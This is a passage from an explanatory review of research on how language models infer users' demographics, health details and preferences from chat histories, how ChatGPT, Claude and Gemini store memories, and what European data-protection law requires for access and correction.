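Users can also correct a profile if they can see it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences that a model had drawn from their own chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences and judged 77.2% accurate. Another 10.2% were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant complained that the system had treated a single request as a habit: "I only asked you one time." UAPM's buffer is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

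The study deliberately included the most sensitive inferences and ones that stood out to participants, so these rates may not hold for a whole profile. Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences and limit who could use some of the accurate ones. Accuracy alone would not satisfy them, since 7% of the inferences were accurate but made them uncomfortable.

Users know their own preferences best, but letting them edit their profile works only if they check it. A screen that shows only the profile would also hide the unconfirmed conclusions held in the buffer. Kim and colleagues recommend that users be able to view and correct their profile, and that the same rules on access and deletion apply to the buffer.

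### The cost of waiting

When a preference has really changed, the answering model keeps using the old one during the wait. The book results may reflect this drawback. Removing the buffer raised the average error from 0.580 to 0.590 but lowered the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, from 0.915 to 0.908. Kim and colleagues suggest that updating at once may avoid some large errors but add small ones.

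After ambiguous ratings, the buffer improved both measures. But these results combine users whose taste had changed with users whose taste had not. Scoring the two groups separately would show more directly how much harm waiting does, and the recorded data should be enough to do this.

The delay also depends on how often new evidence arrives. Someone who rates a book every week could settle the question of drawing guides in about a month, but Ana mentions exercise only three times between March and June. Some changes are never confirmed. In HorizonBench, users often mention a life event without ever stating the preference it changed, so a manager that waits for a second sign could keep the old preference indefinitely.

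How much evidence to require should therefore depend on how much harm each mistake does. If changing the profile wrongly does harm a, and failing to record a real change does harm b, the assistant should change the profile once the probability of a real change exceeds a/(a + b). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and one low rating isn't enough, because it puts the probability at only roughly 18% to 36%. But suppose a user who has always eaten nuts mentions that their lips swelled after a snack. If missing an allergy is 19 times as bad as avoiding nuts unnecessarily, the assistant should act on any probability above 5%. UAPM's rulebook adapts to the user, but it is trained to make accurate predictions, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do.

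## What a model infers from 1,057 people's ChatGPT histories

A language model wrote most of the conversations in the tests described so far. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, instead used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 real people. They removed the messages in which people described themselves, then had a model guess each person's age, gender and country from the rest. Companies and researchers often share chat logs after removing names and similar details, and the study tested whether that protects the people who wrote them. It is also relevant to preference inference because it compares a model's conclusions with what people report about themselves and shows whether more text corrects a mistake.

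### The donated histories

The researchers recruited 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each person downloaded their full ChatGPT history, donated it for a fee and answered a short survey. Collection ended in February 2026, and the oldest conversations date from December 2022. The donors had written 1.24 million messages. After dropping people with very little usable text, Zaman and Garimella had 1,057 donors: 456 from India, 206 from Nigeria, 205 from Brazil and 190 from Pakistan. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied a group of the same size from these donations. Its median member had written 427 messages in 75 conversations.

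The donors are not typical of their countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes them as digitally literate people, many of them students, who were willing to share their history for money. About two thirds are men, although women are the majority in Brazil. Personal matters make up 55% to 64% of the conversations in each country.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, searched all the messages for personal information and found some in 34.5% of them. Jobs and education were the most common subject, followed by habits and mood. Half the donors had revealed something within the first 14% of their messages. The model probably overcounted, because the prompt instructed it to assume that whatever people ask about concerns them. For example, it counted a message about blocking adverts in Firefox as personal.

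### How the model made its guesses

Llama first removed messages that contained direct self-descriptions, such as "I am 25" or "As a mother". It then read the first 5% of each person's remaining history, then the first 10%, and so on up to all of it. At each of the 20 steps, it answered three separate questions, about age bracket, gender and country, and gave a short reason for each answer. Each answer came from a fresh reading of the text, so the model couldn't copy an earlier guess. The researchers compared the answers with the survey.

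The filter's instructions covered only the user's own age, gender, family role, religion and background. A question about a price in naira, Nigeria's currency, would pass the filter, and local currency and slang seem to be among the clues that helped the model. The study measures what the model can infer from the text left after filtering, which includes more clues than writing style.

Zaman and Garimella report the results as weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 based on the precision and recall for each group. Precision is the share of people labeled as members of a group who really belong to it, and recall is the share of the group's members who received the label. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

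For example, Llama correctly labeled 181 of the 360 women and mislabeled 56 men as women. Precision for women is 181/(181 + 56), or 0.76, and recall is 181/360, or 0.50, which gives an F1 of 0.61. The F1 for the 697 men is 0.84. Weighted F1 averages the two scores by group size: (360 × 0.61 + 697 × 0.84) / 1,057 = 0.76.

The table compares Llama with always giving the most common answer and with XGBoost, a conventional classifier that the researchers trained on word counts, writing style and topics.

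| Trait | Weighted F1: Llama | Weighted F1: XGBoost | Weighted F1: most common answer | Correct: Llama | Correct: most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 81.1% | 43.1% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 76.1% | 65.9% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 52.0% | 40.1% |

The result for gender looks less impressive as a percentage. Llama was right for about 76% of these donors, and answering "male" every time would be right for about 66%. On age, Llama did only slightly better than XGBoost. Its clear success was country, though some cases were easy because Brazilian histories contain Portuguese, a strong clue that no filter of this kind removes.

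### Whom the model misread

Llama misclassified 165 of the 360 women (46%) as men, but only 8% of the men as women. It gave no valid answer for another 14 women. It got the country wrong for 25% of Nigerian and 47% of Pakistani users, compared with 5% of Indian users. Given the full histories, it didn't identify the correct age group for any of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

According to the paper's introduction, the misread Nigerian and Pakistani users were mistaken for Americans or Britons. That was the most common mistake, but it can't explain every error, because Llama got 140 people from these two countries wrong and answered "United States" or "United Kingdom" only 113 times in the whole group. Its precision for India implies that it also placed about 60 people from the other three countries in India.

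Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it repeatedly associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with the United States, and contemporary interests with youth. For example, it guessed younger age brackets for users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software. A model's explanations may not reflect how it reached its answers, but these match the pattern of its errors.

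### Whether more text corrects an early mistake

The model could infer much of what it learned about gender and country from the first 5% of a history, about 20 messages for the median donor. At that point, its weighted F1 was 0.71 for gender and 0.70 for country, compared with 0.76 and 0.86 after the full history. The next table shows the share of each group that it identified correctly as it read more.

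| Group | First 25% of history | First 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
| Women | 46.1% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| India | 85.1% | 87.9% | 95.2% |
| Nigeria | 65.5% | 68.4% | 75.2% |
| Brazil | 94.1% | 91.7% | 81.5% |
| Pakistan | 41.1% | 47.4% | 53.2% |
| Aged 18–24 | 51.9% | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| Aged 25–34 | 57.3% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| Aged 35–44 | 37.8% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Aged 45 or over | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

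Four times as much text helped the model correctly identify the gender of only 15 more of the 360 women. More text also corrected some mistakes about country. The model had the wrong country for 183 Nigerian and Pakistani users after a quarter of each history and for 140 by the end, a net drop of about a quarter.

One clear clue, such as a local currency, can establish someone's country even if it appears late. Without the self-descriptions, there may be no such clue to gender. If the model takes technical questions as a sign of a man, each new Linux question from a woman engineer reinforces the mistake. These errors can't come from a wrong entry in memory, because this model had no memory.

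More text also made the model worse at identifying Brazilians. It identified 193 of the 205 from the first quarter of their histories but only 167 from the full histories. The paper doesn't explain why. Later messages may have contained more English, or the model may have become more likely to answer "India" as it read more, which would also help explain why its accuracy for Indian users rose.

Accuracy on age mostly shifted from one bracket to another. Between 25% and 50% of the history, it rose for the youngest group and fell for the next. For exactly one person aged 45 or over, the model was right at the halfway point and wrong again by the end. Among people whose age the model eventually got right, the answer stayed right only after a median of 70% of their history. That figure may exaggerate how much text the model needs, because a single wrong answer restarts the count for that person,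 and overall accuracy dropped from 51.8% to 42.9% at the 65% step before recovering to 52.5% at the next.

We can't tell from these totals exactly how many individual mistakes persisted, because the model may have switched from right to wrong about some people and from wrong to right about others. It later correctly labeled some women it had first taken for men. Among people it eventually labeled correctly and consistently, it needed an average of 36.7% of the history for women and 21.1% for men.

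### ChatGPT compared with search and video histories

Of the Indian donors, 212 also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories, and answered more survey questions. Llama predicted six traits from each source, and the table shows the weighted F1 of its predictions.

| Trait | ChatGPT | YouTube viewing | YouTube searches | Google searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
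| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

ChatGPT histories were about as revealing as the records that advertisers have used for two decades. They were most revealing about age, education and voting, perhaps because people explain their circumstances when they ask for help. Searches revealed more about religion, since looking up how to perform a Muslim prayer is a direct clue. With 212 people, differences of a few hundredths, such as those for gender, may be due to chance.

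The high scores for gender also reflect a group that was 82% male. The model still failed to identify 39% to 53% of the women, depending on the data source. It failed to identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any source, so the failure on older users isn't specific to chat data. The most likely cause is the model's assumptions about what older people do online.

### Exposure and misattribution

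Zaman and Garimella distinguish two harms. The model can expose people who fit its assumptions, since anyone with their supposedly anonymous log can learn traits they never stated, and it can misclassify people who don't fit. If a company used these guesses to decide who sees a job advert or a loan offer, a woman who writes software could miss out because the model classified her as a man, or a Pakistani developer because it placed him in the United States.

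When Monteiro and colleagues showed people inferences from their own ChatGPT histories, their comfort with an inference depended heavily on who would use it. Average comfort on a five-point scale was 3.75 if the AI company used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the participant's behalf. Comfort averaged 1.74 for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. One participant called an accurate inference about legal records and gender identity "a little bit of a violation".

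A more accurate model would reduce misattribution but increase exposure, so better inference can't remove both harms. A company could avoid both by not inferring traits it doesn't need. The size of either harm is still unknown, because the study measured only what the model could infer and didn't track how anyone used the results.

### Traits are not preferences

You can't tell much about what a particular person wants from their age, gender and country. An assistant could work out Ana's age and country and still miss that she exercises better in company. If it guessed her tastes from those traits, it would be relying on a stereotype. So the scores here aren't estimates of how well a model would infer preferences from the same histories.

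Personality is closer to preference and seems harder to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) compared three models' judgments with personality questionnaires from 555 people who had talked about recent experiences in interviews. They concluded that the models had clear limitations and urged caution about psychological uses.

Llama-3.3-70B is also well behind current models. In Zaman and Garimella's preliminary check on 100 samples, accuracy on country was 68% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 83% with Llama-3.3-70B. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models in the same family tend to infer traits more accurately, though size doesn't predict accuracy well across families. A leading model of late 2026 would probably recover more from these histories, unless it refused the task. It might still make the same kinds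 of mistakes, since the much newer models in MirageBench also filled gaps with stereotypes.

### Earlier evidence from Reddit

Three years earlier, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) had tested whether nine models could infer up to eight traits, including location, income and relationship status, from 520 Reddit profiles. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the traits, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%.

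Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, names, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool worked best on obvious clues. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for the traits that human readers had found easiest to infer, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% for the few hardest ones.

GPT-4 identified sex correctly 97.8% of the time, far more often than Llama did with the ChatGPT histories. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the cases. Staab and colleagues labeled people's traits by reading their comments, and the main test used only the labels they felt fairly sure of, so the test for each trait left out anyone whose comments gave no clue to it. Zaman and Garimella scored Llama on everyone, using people's own survey answers, which better indicates how well it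 would do with an ordinary user.

### One conversation about mental health

A model can infer a great deal from a single conversation if the subject is personal. Wang, Keedy and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, using a form of profile recovery. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a chat about feeling low, instructing it to treat personal information as private. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot and later read each transcript and offered up to three guesses for each of 21 attributes.

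The simulated users sent about 12 messages on average. GPT-5.4 found evidence for about 9 of the 21 attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so it recovered about 7. In the worst case it recovered 15, 11 of them on the first guess. That profile described a married 43-year-old health practitioner who worked in a hospital, had a child at home, and had diagnoses of anxiety and depression.

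Accepting any of three guesses makes some attributes too easy. The scale for psychological distress has only three levels, so three different guesses always include the right one. The model's first guess was right 64.8% of the time, well above the 33% expected from chance.

The models in LifeSim-Eval, which inferred broad preferences from one conversation, did much worse than GPT-5.4. But they had to mark every preference as low or high, while GPT-5.4 could leave an attribute blank. Many of GPT-5.4's attributes were also concrete facts, such as marital status.

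Longer conversations revealed only slightly more about the user. Length explained about 4% of the variation in how many attributes the model tried to infer. This fits the donated histories, where the first few messages already revealed a lot.

Wang and colleagues' simulation probably exaggerates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about who they are. The researchers compared their simulated transcripts with real counselling sessions and found that both gave evidence of about nine attributes. But 86% of the simulated conversations indicated how depressed the user was, compared with 27% of the real ones. Only 25% of the simulated conversations indicated the person's sex, compared with 86% of the real ones.

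### Profiles that show in an agent's choices

In all these studies, someone reads what the user wrote. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (September 2026), Li, Xiao and colleagues showed that an outsider can learn about a user without seeing anything the user wrote. An agent that books and buys things for a user deals with other people and businesses, and its choices reflect the user profile it consults. If Ana's agent always asked gyms about group classes, the gyms could work out that she prefers company.

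The researchers inferred hidden information from the ordinary behaviour of several commercial memory services and a complete personal assistant, without seeing the stored records. They used invented histories, so no real user was at risk. Screening the agent's replies one at a time still left much of the information recoverable. Tighter controls that took earlier requests into account reduced the leakage but also made the agent less useful, because a profile helps the user only by changing what the agent does.

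## What ChatGPT's memory keeps about its users

ChatGPT saves most of its memories about users without being asked. Two research groups have examined thousands of these memories in real users' accounts. Both studied an older design, which OpenAI replaced as the default in 2026.

### From saved entries to "dreaming"

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short entries called saved memories. The model added entries during conversations, usually after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, the entries tended to go out of date, and ChatGPT retained nothing that wasn't saved to the list.

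In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads a user's past conversations and writes memories from them, including things the user mentioned only in passing. The process at first supplemented the saved entries, but the 2026 version works without them. It keeps a broad description of the user and continually updates it, although ChatGPT can still consult past chats.

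Dreaming also revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". If the memory isn't updated, a user who is back home in California and wants a takeaway dinner gets a list of restaurants in Singapore.

This should prevent some belief-update failures, but a trip is an easy case because it has an end date. A remark about a broken leg, like the one in STALE, doesn't reveal when the user will cycle again.

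OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory on recalling relevant facts, following preferences, and accounting for the passage of time, and reports that the new system improves on all three. None of these tests counts unsupported entries, and a memory that contains every fact the user has stated could also contain several wrong guesses.

### What users can see and change

Under the new design, users see a memory summary instead of a list of entries. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in October 2026, they can type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or select "Don't mention this again". The summary may leave out less relevant or unsuitable details. Below an answer, ChatGPT may list the chats, files or emails it drew on, but this list can also be incomplete. A user could therefore correct every mistake in the summary and still get answers based on a wrong conclusion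 that the summary omits.

Erasing a fact can take several steps. "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the source. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat. If Ana wanted ChatGPT to forget her knee pain, she would have to delete both, then check her archived chats, her files and any connected apps, such as Gmail. Turning memory off wouldn't delete her chats, and ChatGPT could use them again if she turned it back on.

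After a user corrects a memory, the background process could repeat the error if it rereads the chats that led to it. The correction will probably last only if the system also records that the user made it.

### Memory in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, also saves memories on its own. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, this is on by default for individual users. Claude stores the memories as separate topics, and users can read, edit or delete each one. Zaman and Hoque, who carried out one of the two audits, instead describe Claude's memory as relying mainly on files and instructions that users manage themselves.

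By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users can choose to include them, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves one. Anthropic excludes some information altogether, including criminal history and immigration status. These rules limit the harm from wrong inferences, but users with a long-term illness must either turn the setting on or keep explaining their condition.

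According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the guidance published with it, Gemini's memory feature generates "personalized insights" from past chats and may use sensitive information in them. Users can stop Gemini from using what they said in a chat by deleting the chat, whereas deleting a chat with Claude leaves the related memories in place.

### Advertising and age estimates

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also use past chats and memories to choose which adverts people see, if their settings allow it. Users can turn this off without turning off memory. OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on 9 February 2026, for users of its Free and Go plans. Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks, but no chats or memories. OpenAI doesn't place adverts near conversations about health or politics, and it did not initially offer personalized adverts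 in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

A misreading could therefore affect the adverts a user sees as well as ChatGPT's answers. If the memory wrongly recorded that Ana belongs to a gym, she might start to see adverts for sports equipment. Clicking on one could influence later adverts, but it wouldn't add anything to ChatGPT's memory of her, so it couldn't reinforce the error there.

Other companies have made different choices. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalize adverts and other content in most regions. It doesn't use some sensitive topics, such as trade union membership, for advertising. Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show adverts and promises to tell users if that changes. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were less comfortable with advertisers using inferences about them than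 with the AI company doing so.

ChatGPT also estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists among its signals the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the service and the age of the account. It doesn't mention stored memories. The estimate can override the birth date a user gave and move an adult into a version for teenagers, with extra limits on content. The adult can reverse this by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona, so people may have to give up more personal information to correct a wrong inference.

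The model that read the donated ChatGPT histories made errors on age, but these don't show how often OpenAI's system fails, because that system uses more signals and only has to separate teenagers from adults. It does use topics, though, so it could make similar errors about adults whose interests seem youthful.

### What 65 people's saved memories contained

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, most of them in Europe or the United States. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memory entries for 65 of them. In the conversations that produced these entries, about 9% of the users' messages led to one.

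Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request, which the researchers identified by words such as "remember" and "save". The trigger words they list are all English, although 30 of the 65 users mainly used other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. But Zaman and Hoque found a similar result in the other audit, where they also searched for requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. They found that 95.36% of 7,051 entries were saved without a request.

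OpenAI disclosed on its help pages at the time that ChatGPT might save useful details without a request. The entries on sensitive subjects are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health, religion and political opinions. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the entries and found such data in 7% of them, or about 144. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive subjects, about 60 of these entries would have been saved without a request. The count is approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on the legal categories.

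GPT-4o also found personal data in 28% of the entries and psychological information in 52%. Some of the psychological entries are intimate, such as one recording a user's fear of failure in career decisions. But 73% of the psychological entries involve desires, a category that includes everyday preferences and goals, so about 38% of all entries record something the user wants or likes.

Desires and intentions greatly outnumber passing emotions in ChatGPT's memory, so Dash and colleagues conclude that it favours lasting information. But they define desires as lasting and didn't check whether people still had them months later. A request for a gym routine, for example, may reflect a desire that lasts only a week.

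### How well the entries match what people said

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's full history. The average was 63% when they compared memories with only the conversation so far, and 47% with only the message that triggered them.

Word overlap is a weak test of accuracy. Suppose someone writes "My sister likes to exercise alone", and ChatGPT saves "User likes to exercise alone". Four of the entry's five words match, so it scores 80%, although it describes the wrong person. The full history also includes earlier memories, so if ChatGPT saved a wrong conclusion in March and repeated it in June, the March entry would count as support for the June one.

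A second measure is more informative. GPT-4o rated how well each entry followed from the user's full history:

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

In one weakly supported case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". This is probably true, but the user may have been choosing music for someone else. Some entries seemed unsupported only because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. So at most about 9% of the entries were poorly supported, or about three for each of the 65 users.

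Rates of over-inference were several times higher in MirageBench. Both results can be right, because MirageBench's tasks required models to fill in missing information, while ChatGPT's memory program could select which messages to save. It recorded nothing about most subjects, and what it did save usually restated something the user had just said.

A model can still infer too much from a well-grounded memory. For example, a model that reads "User likes Nirvana" before planning a birthday party might assume that the user wears flannel shirts and hates pop music. Dash and colleagues examined only what ChatGPT stored, so their results don't show how often this happens.

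Grounding also doesn't show that a preference is stable. If ChatGPT had saved "User wants a gym routine" when Ana asked for one in March, the entry would have accurately recorded her request, but by September it would have been a poor guide to what she would enjoy.

### A cough that becomes a condition

Zaman and Hoque focused on health. They audited 179,057 conversations from the donated histories that Zaman and Garimella used to study demographic inference, and the 7,051 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about 766 of the donors. The two studies are not independent, because anything unusual about the donors could affect both.

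According to Zaman and Hoque, ChatGPT stores temporary symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits. In one anonymized entry, it recorded that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough", a mild evening fever and some shortness of breath when walking.

Suppose this user had described a bad week in January and was well again by February. The record would have been fair when ChatGPT wrote it, but the present tense and the word "persistent" make the illness look lasting. In May the user asks how to get fit, and ChatGPT suggests short, gentle walks because of the record. The user doesn't know why the advice is so cautious and asks how to make the walks more interesting. That question looks like evidence that the user prefers light exercise or can't manage more, and ChatGPT may save that conclusion too.

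The mistake has now spread through the memory and through the user's next question, the two paths that Xiao and colleagues studied. An entry that read "had a cough and fever in January" would have kept the same information and done little harm. Dreaming could in principle reword the entry this way, as it does for the trip to Singapore, but a cough has no scheduled end, and few people tell an assistant that they have recovered.

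It isn't clear how often ChatGPT's entries go wrong like this. Zaman and Hoque print example memories without the messages they came from, so readers can't tell how much ChatGPT changed. The examples are better evidence that ChatGPT records temporary symptoms as lasting than that it turns symptoms into diagnoses. An entry about treatment for depression, for instance, may just repeat what the user said.

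Their counts don't settle the matter either. The table compares how common four kinds of health information were in conversations and in memory.

| Type of information | Share of conversations | Share of memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and physical state | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Stigmatized conditions, such as mental illness or HIV | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Names of hospitals, clinics or doctors | 1.8% | 2.7% |
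| Medical record numbers and similar identifiers | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| High or extreme privacy risk overall | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Symptoms were about half as common in ChatGPT's memory as in conversations, while identifying details were more common. The overall share of information with a high privacy risk was the same in both. So ChatGPT doesn't seem to have favoured high-risk information in general, though it may have kept identifying details more readily than symptoms.

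These figures are rough because a model, Llama-3.3-70B, assigned the labels, which sometimes conflict. It marked 41% of memory entries as containing health information, but it also gave 82% of entries the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserved for text with no personal health information. The instructions also told it to assume that any symptom or drug concerned the user unless the user said otherwise. But one of the printed examples, a question about how long flare-ups last in people newly diagnosed with HIV, could have come from a patient's worried friend.

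### Ways to limit what ChatGPT saves

Zaman and Hoque recommend that an assistant show a notice whenever it saves a health detail, with buttons to undo the save or edit the detail, and offer separate memory settings for sensitive subjects. Claude already has versions of both. ChatGPT shows notices for saved memories, but they didn't always appear in the researchers' tests. OpenAI is more cautious with its health-care customers, turning the new memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and telling them not to enter protected patient information when they use it.

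Dash and colleagues propose a tool, Attribution Shield, that rewrites a message before ChatGPT reads it so that the message no longer describes the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on 36 messages, human annotators judged that rewriting preserved the usefulness of the answer in 87% to 91% of cases, depending on the version of the tool. Rewriting also removes details that would help the assistant. If a question about exercise no longer mentions the user's bad knee, ChatGPT may give advice that hurts the knee.

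Neither audit can show whether dreaming has made ChatGPT's memory more accurate. Researchers may also find this harder to check because, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the data users can export from ChatGPT no longer includes memory entries.

### Access and correction under European law

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Almost everything stored in a user's ChatGPT memory meets this definition, including "User likes Nirvana". GPT-4o labelled only 28% of entries as personal data, which is therefore too low as a legal estimate. The figure probably reflects how many entries contain obvious details such as names.

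Inferences also count as personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests, it held that the special categories of personal data include information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, such as a partner's name that indicates someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a memory about where a user prays could count as religious data even if it doesn't mention a religion.

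Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, and Dash and colleagues' participants used it to obtain their histories. Omitting memories from ChatGPT's standard export would not by itself break the law, because users can also make a formal request. Anthropic includes memory in Claude's exports.

The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected. In *Nowak*, the court explained that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers afterwards, because the script is supposed to show what the candidate knew on the day. Likewise, a statement that the user had a cough in January stays accurate, but a statement that they have one now becomes inaccurate when they recover, and an assistant giving advice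 needs the current fact.

A preference is harder to check than an illness, but the user is usually the best authority on it. The right to correction doesn't help people who want to restrict the use of an accurate inference, as some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants did. They need other rights, such as the right to object to the use of their data or to withdraw consent. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory under EU and UK law, so users there can withdraw their consent. Google also accepts requests to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses.

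The law requires more when a company uses a profile to make an important decision automatically. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data. The rule doesn't cover something as minor as a suggestion to join a gym, but it probably would cover a loan refused automatically because of something in a chatbot's profile.
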